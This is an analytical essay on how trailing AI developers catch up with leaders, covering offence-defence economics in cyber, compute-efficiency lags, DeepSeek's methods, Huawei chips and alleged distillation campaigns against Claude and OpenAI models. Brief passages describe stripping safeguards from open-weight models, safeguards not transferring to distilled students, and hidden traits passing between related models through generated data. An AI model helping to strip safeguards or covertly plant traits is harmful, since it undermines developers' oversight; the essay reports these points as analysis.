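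Even with the same weapons, the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, criticise a common definition of this balance, under which an attacker who needs $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence must need $6 million to defeat a $2 million one. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, which is easy to walk around. Germany invaded France in 1940 by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done better.

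Missile defence probably works the other way. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, an attacker fires $A$ missiles at a ship and the defender fires $D$ interceptors, divided equally among them. If each interceptor hits its missile with probability $P$, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability $Q$, the expected number of hits is

$$Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}.$$

If $P = 0.8$, $Q = 1$ and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, an attack with 10 missiles scores 0.4 hits on average. An attack with 100 missiles scores 4, even though the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors. Scaling up would favour the defence only if the defender could fill the sky with so many interceptors that nothing got through, but the interceptors would probably interfere with each other before that point.

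Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of achieving full coverage because they can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, though they call this "plausible but far from certain". If they are right, cheap drones help attackers at first and defenders later.

### How much a head start is worth to defenders

Finding flaws in software follows the same pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, although here both sides are looking for the same thing. A program contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defenders find $D$, and the defenders fix whatever they find. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

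$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right).$$

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. It also includes a case where both sides use the same tool and find exactly the same flaws.

| Tools | Defenders find | Attacker finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic tools on both sides | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| better tools for defenders only | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| better tools on both sides | 30 | 30 | 21 |
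| better tools, identical discoveries | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| excellent tools on both sides | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| perfect tools on both sides | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If everyone gets a better tool at once, it helps attackers until each side can find half of the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If only defenders get it, attackers have fewer flaws to use, whatever share each side could already find. This is the argument for giving a new model to defenders first.

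If attackers get the tool later, the value of the defenders' head start depends mainly on how far the two sides' discoveries overlap. If their searches are independent, defenders who stopped at 30 flaws would face 21 unfixed ones, as if they had never had a head start. To benefit from it, they would need to keep searching until attackers got the tool. If both sides found the same flaws, the head start would protect defenders completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite evidence, which they consider inconclusive, that human searchers seldom find the same flaws, but suggest that the discoveries of highly optimised automated tools might overlap more. Researchers could test this for a leading developer's model and a trailing developer's model by running both on the same code and checking whether the trailing model mostly finds flaws that the leading one has already found.

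Anthropic tried the defenders-first approach in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the Firefox team, which had access to the model, fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average.

The figure comes from the company that sells the model, in a paper arguing for tighter chip controls on China, but a change that large is hard to dismiss. It shows that defenders can find and fix flaws much faster, but not how many remain. A twentyfold rise could mean that Firefox's developers had fixed nearly all the flaws or that they had only begun to discover how many there were. If later searches with the same model found fewer and fewer new flaws, that would suggest the developers were close to exhausting what it could detect. New code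 also brings new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them.

A head start protects users only if defenders can find a flaw, write the fix and get it installed before attackers have a comparable model. On most measurements, open-weight models are four to seven months behind leading models in cyber capability. If Fasano and colleagues are right to liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners had about five months before anyone could download a similar model. That is probably long enough to fix a browser, which has a professional security team and updates itself, but unlikely to be long enough for industrial machinery that its owners update every few years, if ever. Organisations outside Glasswing benefited from fixes to software they had in common with the partners, but could not use the model early to check their own code.

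A weaker model remains dangerous wherever such gaps persist. Its rank among AI models matters less than whether it can find one flaw its target hasn't fixed. A hospital running two-year-old software, for example, could be vulnerable to a model well behind the frontier. Kovenock and Roberson describe contests in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs only one. The weaker side's 2.5 fronts out of ten would be a clear defeat in the ordinary Blotto game, but more than enough to win a contest of this kind. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer can't keep it from attackers.

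Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the developers that spend most on compute to meet dangerous capabilities first. Those developers could then use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models catch up. But Pilz and colleagues warn that fields such as biotechnology may favour attack so heavily that even a stronger model cannot provide a defence. A six-month lead would be worth much less there than in software, unless governments used it to restrict access to the dangerous capability or prepare for an outbreak.

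### One model on many fronts

The terms "attack" and "defence" fit the users of AI models better than the developers. A cheap drone can destroy an expensive aircraft, but GLM-5.3 doesn't stop Claude Opus 5.5 from working. Developers mostly compete to build models that do the same tasks better or more cheaply, which Dawkins and Krebs would call a symmetric race.

Blotto also assumes that resources used on one front are unavailable on the others. That is true of soldiers but not of a trained model, which can write code, prove theorems and look for software flaws at the same time. Kovenock and Roberson examine a closer case, an "infrastructure investment" that adds the same force on every front. Suppose there are ten fronts, each worth 10, and both sides can buy as much force as they like at a price of 1 per unit. One side can also spend 20 on an investment that adds 5 units on every front,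 which would otherwise cost 50. The investment raises that side's expected profit from 0 to 30, while its rival's stays at 0.

A leader with much more compute has an advantage of this kind. It can improve its model at most tasks in a single training run, so a follower that has concentrated on one task may lose its lead there when the next general model comes out. The fronts are still partly separate. Kimi K3, for example, led at web pages but trailed badly in cyber. Chips that are running a model are also closer to Blotto's soldiers, because each can work on only one front at a time. A chip used to search for flaws in a browser cannot serve paying customers at the same time, so a developer short of compute has to choose between the two.

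Success on one front can also help on others, an effect that Blotto leaves out because it only counts victories. Anthropic divides the competition between the United States and China into model capability, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It ranks capability first, partly because better models are easier to sell. The ranking suits Anthropic, which is strongest in capability, but the company accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

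Trailing developers' models are also general-purpose. A developer that wants only to win coding customers will probably still produce a model better at finding software flaws, because writing code and finding flaws in it both require understanding code. Defenders therefore cannot use trailing developers' stated goals to judge how much time they have.

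## Reaching the same capability with less computing power

Most trailing AI developers are trying to build the same kind of general-purpose model as the leaders, but with less compute. They can get close because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues, who cite these figures, explain how falling costs can let followers reach the leader's old level while the leader stays ahead.

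### Cheaper training for everyone

In their model, a developer spends $i$ dollars on compute. Hardware prices determine how many arithmetic operations $F$ the money buys, and training methods determine the performance $p$ that those operations produce:

$$F = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(F) = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets for its money. It rises when chips become cheaper or methods improve, and Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this increase. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that developers get more performance for a given budget, which helps the biggest spender as well.

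Suppose a model must reach a certain level of capability before it can find serious software flaws. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. Better methods later let a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, reach it too, but by then the largest developer has used the same methods to build a more capable model.

The size of the remaining gap follows from a formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to models they had placed on a single scale using 38 benchmarks:

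$$p = k \ln F + m.$$

Here $m$ stands for the quality of the methods and $k$ for how much capability increases with compute. If the leader and a trailing developer use the same methods, $m$ cancels out, so better methods don't change the gap between them, which is $k \ln (F_{\text{leader}}/F_{\text{trailing}})$. With the paper's average estimate of 0.168 for $k$, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so this equals a little over eight months of progress.

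The leader loses this advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer produces a noticeably better digit reader. Followers can catch up on any task with such a ceiling. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better model may keep beating a slightly worse one however good both become.

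Leading developers widen the gap by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than rivals pay to rent them.

Leaders have also increased their spending on compute quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A trailing developer needs similar growth to keep the ratio of its compute to theirs from falling.

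### How long catching up should take

A simple calculation shows how a disadvantage in compute turns into a lag. Suppose the leader trains a model with $R$ times as much compute as a trailing developer has. The trailing developer's compute stays constant, and it can use every new method as soon as anyone discovers it. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. If it divides the requirement by $g$ each year, the trailing developer can match the leader's model after $t$ years, when $g^t = R$. Therefore

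$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

Each further tenfold disadvantage in compute adds the same amount of time to the lag. If $g$ were 10, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be one year behind, and a developer with a hundredth would be two years behind. If the leader could keep its methods secret for six months and nobody else discovered them, both lags would be six months longer.

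Researchers disagree widely about $g$. A 2024 study led by Ho put it at about 3, using language models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, one of about 3 and one of about 4, the latter a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of a factor of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they needed to know how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. They estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. Using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, while the two earlier generations give 4 or 5, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The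 central estimate rose to 9 when they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models. That estimate may be the better guide for a trailing developer, which wants to reach an existing level of capability with as little compute as possible.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, directly measures how fast the least compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median fall across levels is a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives 60, but the weights are subjective. The forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

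Part of the difference is due to definitions. MIRI includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, but the 2024 study does not. Ho and colleagues left out models trained on other models' outputs. Including them makes catch-up look faster, because the compute used for the stronger model isn't counted.

The table shows what these factors would mean for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. The last column assumes that both developers' compute grows fourfold a year, which adds $\ln 4$ to the denominator of the formula.

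| Yearly catch-up factor | Source | Lag with constant compute | Lag if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

This example is only illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows their real compute ratios. A tenfold gap is plausible between the United States and China. Anthropic cites a study estimating that American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as Chinese developers if the US government tightened its chip controls.

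Researchers have observed lags towards the short end of the table. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek's paper on its latest models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the lag in reasoning at about three to six months. With a tenfold compute disadvantage, a seven-month lag would require a catch-up factor of about 52 if the trailing developer's compute stays constant, or 13 if it grows fourfold a year.

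A smaller compute disadvantage would also explain the seven-month gap. With a factor of 6 and fourfold growth, a leader with only about 6.4 times as much compute as the follower would be seven months ahead. The ratio could easily be this small for individual training runs, even if the leader has far more chips in total, because it uses many of them to serve customers. A third possibility is that trailing developers learn from the leaders' models as well as from published methods.

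Comparing two models directly is a poor way to estimate $g$. Grok 4 used roughly 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which matched it about half a year later. Taken literally, that implies a factor of several thousand a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed for that level of capability, or Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is too high.

The formula may be too optimistic for a developer with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few major changes save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. The main one is the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Scale made little difference to the savings from many of the other improvements tested. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so some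 of the apparent steady progress in methods may come from using existing methods at larger scales, where they save more. A trailing developer that cannot train at such scales would gain less from those few major changes than the leader does.

But cheaper hardware shortens the lag. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. For a developer with a fixed dollar budget, this would reduce the longest lag in the table from 25 months to 20. Developers that cannot legally buy the best chips may not get the full benefit.

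### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek has described its methods in unusual detail. V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its parameters belong to separate groups called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small component selects a few experts and the rest go unused. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its successor, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion, or about 3%.

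A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training. That is three times as many as for V3 and about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would need 33 times as much compute, but it would probably also be more capable, so the saving at equal capability is smaller.

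Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not memory use, because any expert could be needed for the next token. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes and would need six chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each. A developer therefore needs many chips to run one copy of the model, and those chips have to exchange data constantly.

Long texts also take up memory. To produce each new token, a language model uses the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It stores a set of numbers for each of those tokens in what is called the key-value cache. With ordinary attention, both the cache and the computation per new token grow with the length of the text. V3 already compressed these numbers, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens.

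V4 does this with two alternating kinds of layer. One kind merges small groups of tokens, then runs a quick search for the merged entries most relevant to the current token. The other merges much larger groups and uses all the merged entries. Merging every 100 tokens, for example, would reduce a million-token text to 10,000 entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since those usually matter most.

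*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needs. V4-Flash, a smaller version, needs 10% and 7%. These are DeepSeek's own estimates, and the savings on an ordinary chat would be much smaller. The savings matter most for AI agents, which can work on one task for hours and accumulate a very long record.

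DeepSeek also stores numbers less precisely. Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per number, but DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of V3's training. V4 stores its experts in 4 bits per number, which allows only 16 different values but halves the memory they need compared with 8 bits. Rounding a finished model that coarsely can damage it, so DeepSeek applies the rounding during post-training, while the model can still adapt. The 4-bit format doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

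A fourth saving comes from keeping chips busy. When experts are on different chips, each chip can spend a lot of time waiting for data. DeepSeek's software splits the experts into batches, so that a chip works on one batch while the data for the next is still arriving. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster in ordinary use than it did without this overlap.

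Trailing developers have adopted each other's methods. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5 uses the selective form of attention that DeepSeek introduced before V4. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that Moonshot had already shown to work on large models. Sharing methods helps trailing developers reach old levels of capability sooner, but it does not necessarily narrow the gap, because leading developers can read the same papers.

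DeepSeek's methods became famous because of a widely misunderstood cost figure. The company estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, started from V3, and DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training at $294,000. Many commentators compared these numbers with American companies' total spending on AI.

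The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. A newcomer could not have built V3 for that amount, because it would first have needed the knowledge from those experiments and access to about 2,000 H800s. The figure is still useful for comparing final training runs, and by that measure V3 was cheap.

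### Weaker chips in larger numbers

Better methods reduce the need for chips but don't remove it. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the US company Nvidia is the world's largest supplier. Epoch AI compares their output by converting it into the equivalent number of H100s, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
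| 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Data read from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Approximate price (Huawei's is an assumption) | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips produced, all types | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks it could be 6% at most. The estimate of Huawei's output for the previous year, about 800,000 chips, is close to the 805,000 that the research firm SemiAnalysis reported. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, so the compute gap between China and the US is much smaller than the production gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

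The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will make enough of it in 2026 for only about 240,000 Ascend chips. Huawei makes up the shortfall with slower memory, smuggled parts and a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

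Huawei's other problem is that each of its chips is less powerful than Nvidia's. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Based on specifications, Nvidia's next chips will increase its performance advantage per chip from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

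To compensate, Huawei links more chips together. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips through its fastest network. Huawei sells a system with 384 chips and plans to ship one with up to 8,192 by the end of the year. Every chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links that may be congested.

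Mixture-of-experts models suit this design fairly well. When each chip holds a different expert, no chip has to store or compute much, and the messages between chips are small. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that each gigabyte per second of network speed can supply data for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, so an Ascend 950DT doing 8-bit arithmetic needs about 160 gigabytes per second. Huawei's planned system is specified to offer 1,000, but that is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, and congestion could reduce how fast it arrives.

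Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Its computers use 170 megawatts and it cost $6.4 billion, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 1.8 kilowatts and $68,000 for a second Huawei-chip site that ByteDance may be using. An actual H100 in a standard eight-chip server needs about 1.3 kilowatts, and Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt.

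Electricity is still a small part of the cost. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one H100 equivalent at Horinger for a year would cost about $1,100, so five years of power would cost about 7% as much as the equipment and buildings. A developer that cannot get better chips can tolerate that expense, but the shortage of chips is harder to overcome. Horinger is among the larger Chinese sites, yet Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

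Software is another disadvantage of Chinese chips, especially in training. Leading developers have tested Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

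Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei's chips are better value for running models than for training them. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and at the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same memory speed per dollar. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and arithmetic matters more in training.

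This may be why DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only to serve users, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). The order would equal half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. If the plan works, DeepSeek could keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

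Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Renting avoids the penalties in power and software, but the renter can lose access at short notice. Tom's Hardware cites reports that tighter US rules have left some of this capacity idle, and that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. Axios reports that other restricted chips have reached China through smuggling networks, but developers that depend on smuggled chips cannot count on a steady supply.

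### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some observers think the shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more inventive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links limited access to chips with new training techniques and a greater concern for efficiency. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips to comply with US rules, and wrote software that hid much of the delay. Epoch AI adds that developers who push Ascend chips to their limits will find faults for Huawei to fix, as leading developers have long done for Nvidia.

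Anthropic argues that efficiency depends on compute, because finding a better method takes experiments and a developer with more chips can run more of them. The improvement then multiplies the compute the developer already has. Anthropic also expects the advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it wants tighter chip controls, but DeepSeek's own work offers some support. When DeepSeek tested a promising way of connecting a model's layers, training often became unstable in models with many layers. Problems that appear only in larger models take a lot of compute to find and fix.

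Developers also have reason to save compute even when they aren't short of it. Anthropic is spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, so a method that cut its needs by 10% would save almost $4 billion. Researchers at Google, which has more compute than almost anyone, invented two of the main methods for saving it, the transformer and the modern form of mixture-of-experts.

Trailing developers may look more inventive than they are because they publish more. A leader that discovered a better form of attention in 2026 would probably keep it secret, and outsiders would see only a cheaper or faster model. A shortage of computing power has clearly influenced what DeepSeek works on, particularly memory and communication between chips. There is little evidence that such a shortage makes a developer better at research overall, and a severe enough one would leave too few chips for experiments.

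Epoch AI suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, could account for most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If so, the assumption that followers have free access to new methods is weaker, because developers can describe an algorithm in a paper but rarely release their best data. A trailing developer can still get useful data by distilling the leader's model.

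## Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation began as a way for developers to make their own models cheaper. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described how to train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, and leading AI developers still distil their own models into cheaper versions. A trailing developer can do the same with a rival's model if it can collect enough of that model's answers. It pays for the answers and the training, but not for the research behind the rival's model.

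### From the teacher's answers to a trained student

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student has normally finished pre-training, which gives it fluent language and a great deal of knowledge, so distillation mostly shortens post-training.

The developer first chooses tasks that the teacher does well and the student does badly, such as tracing a software fault. The teacher can also write many of these tasks, which saves specialists the time of devising them.

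The developer then collects the teacher's answers. A model can write out the solution to a hard problem in a few minutes, while a mathematician might need an hour. Answers that include the reasoning are usually more useful than answers alone, because the student can learn the intermediate steps.

Next, the developer filters the answers by running code against tests, comparing results with known solutions or asking a model to grade them. Automatic filtering reduces the need for human checking. It also saves compute, because a bad example takes as much compute to train on as a good one.

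To train the student, the developer adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. For a task $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

$L$ is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Hinton's method used the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which contain more information than the single output the teacher produced. A rival usually sees only the text, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

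The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Imitation greatly reduces the number of attempts this step requires. If imitation raises the student's success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in four, the student needs an average of four attempts, rather than 1,000, to produce a success to learn from.

### What students learn and what they miss

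Early attempts to imitate a leader's model mostly copied its style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models came little or no closer to ChatGPT on skills that the imitation data hardly covered. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

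Reasoning transferred much better. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from R1. One of these models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, that model solved only 47%.

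A small number of examples from a leading model can be enough to improve another model's reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, selected from a pool of 59,000, with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's score on 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15. The model scored 11 when trained on 1,000 questions picked at random from the pool, and 16 when trained on all 59,000. Thirty problems make a coarse test. Since 1,000 examples cannot contain much mathematics, the model had probably acquired most of what it needed in pre-training and learned from the examples to reason at greater length.

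The best model isn't always the best teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* and found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, than from R1, which scored higher on some of the reasoning tests. They also found that filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference. A trailing developer may therefore get much of what it needs for mathematics from models it can freely download. Nobody has shown that this holds for long tasks such as running a software project.

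Some traits transfer only between models that are closely related. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and trained a student model on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student came to prefer owls too, but not when its base model differed from the teacher's. A rival company's model probably cannot pick up hidden traits this way.

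Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that student models can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. It suggests this happens because general reasoning improves performance at almost everything. It also warns that the teacher model's safeguards do not transfer to the student. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic has not published the design or numerical results of the research behind the first.

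### Why copying alone doesn't put the student ahead

A perfect imitation of the leader's model would be only as capable as that model. By the time the trailing developer has collected the model's answers and trained on them, the leader may be testing a successor.

A student can beat its teacher at a particular skill by learning only from the teacher's successes. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and the developer collects four independent attempts at each. About 97% of the problems ($1 - 0.4^4$) will have at least one correct attempt. A student trained only on the correct attempts could end up above 60%, although the *OpenThoughts* result suggests that the gain may be small. The student would still have no examples of problems that the teacher never solves. The leader can also use this method on its own model, and can start earlier.

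A student can also learn from several teachers, for example coding from one and mathematics from another. It might then have fewer weaknesses than any of them, but it would probably not beat each teacher at that teacher's best subject.

Reinforcement learning gives a trailing developer a better chance of overtaking the leader than imitation does. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert human Go players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the imitative one in more than 80% of games. Go, mathematics and some programming tasks provide a clear score to learn from, but much other valuable work doesn't. Large-scale reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, which most trailing developers lack.

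Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, according to the Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting Claude's outputs. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.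 Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests there within 24 hours.

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, Bloomberg). By September, Anthropic was alleging that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen. It also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of passing their users' conversations to Claude and training on its replies. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

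On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to collect its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a central part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

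| Accused | Alleged scale | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges with Claude | before 23 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million exchanges with Claude | before 23 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | 13 million exchanges with Claude | before 23 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges with Claude | April to June 2026 | Eastland |
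| Alibaba | 151 million exchanges with Claude | May to July 2026 | Anthropic |
| six Chinese companies | billions of tokens from several US developers' models | since at least late 2024 | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| people associated with Moonshot, in part | 16,000 requests to OpenAI's models | 24 and 25 July 2026 | The Tribune |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so at least 120 million of the exchanges in the later count either took place after the period covered by the letter or had gone unnoticed by Anthropic.

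These are allegations by companies with a commercial interest and by the government of a rival country. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular developers "with high confidence", but outsiders cannot check the account data it relies on. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

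Some details in the advisory are also odd. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which both came out months earlier. The agencies may mean later updates of those models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 appeared in June and K3 in July, so that data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

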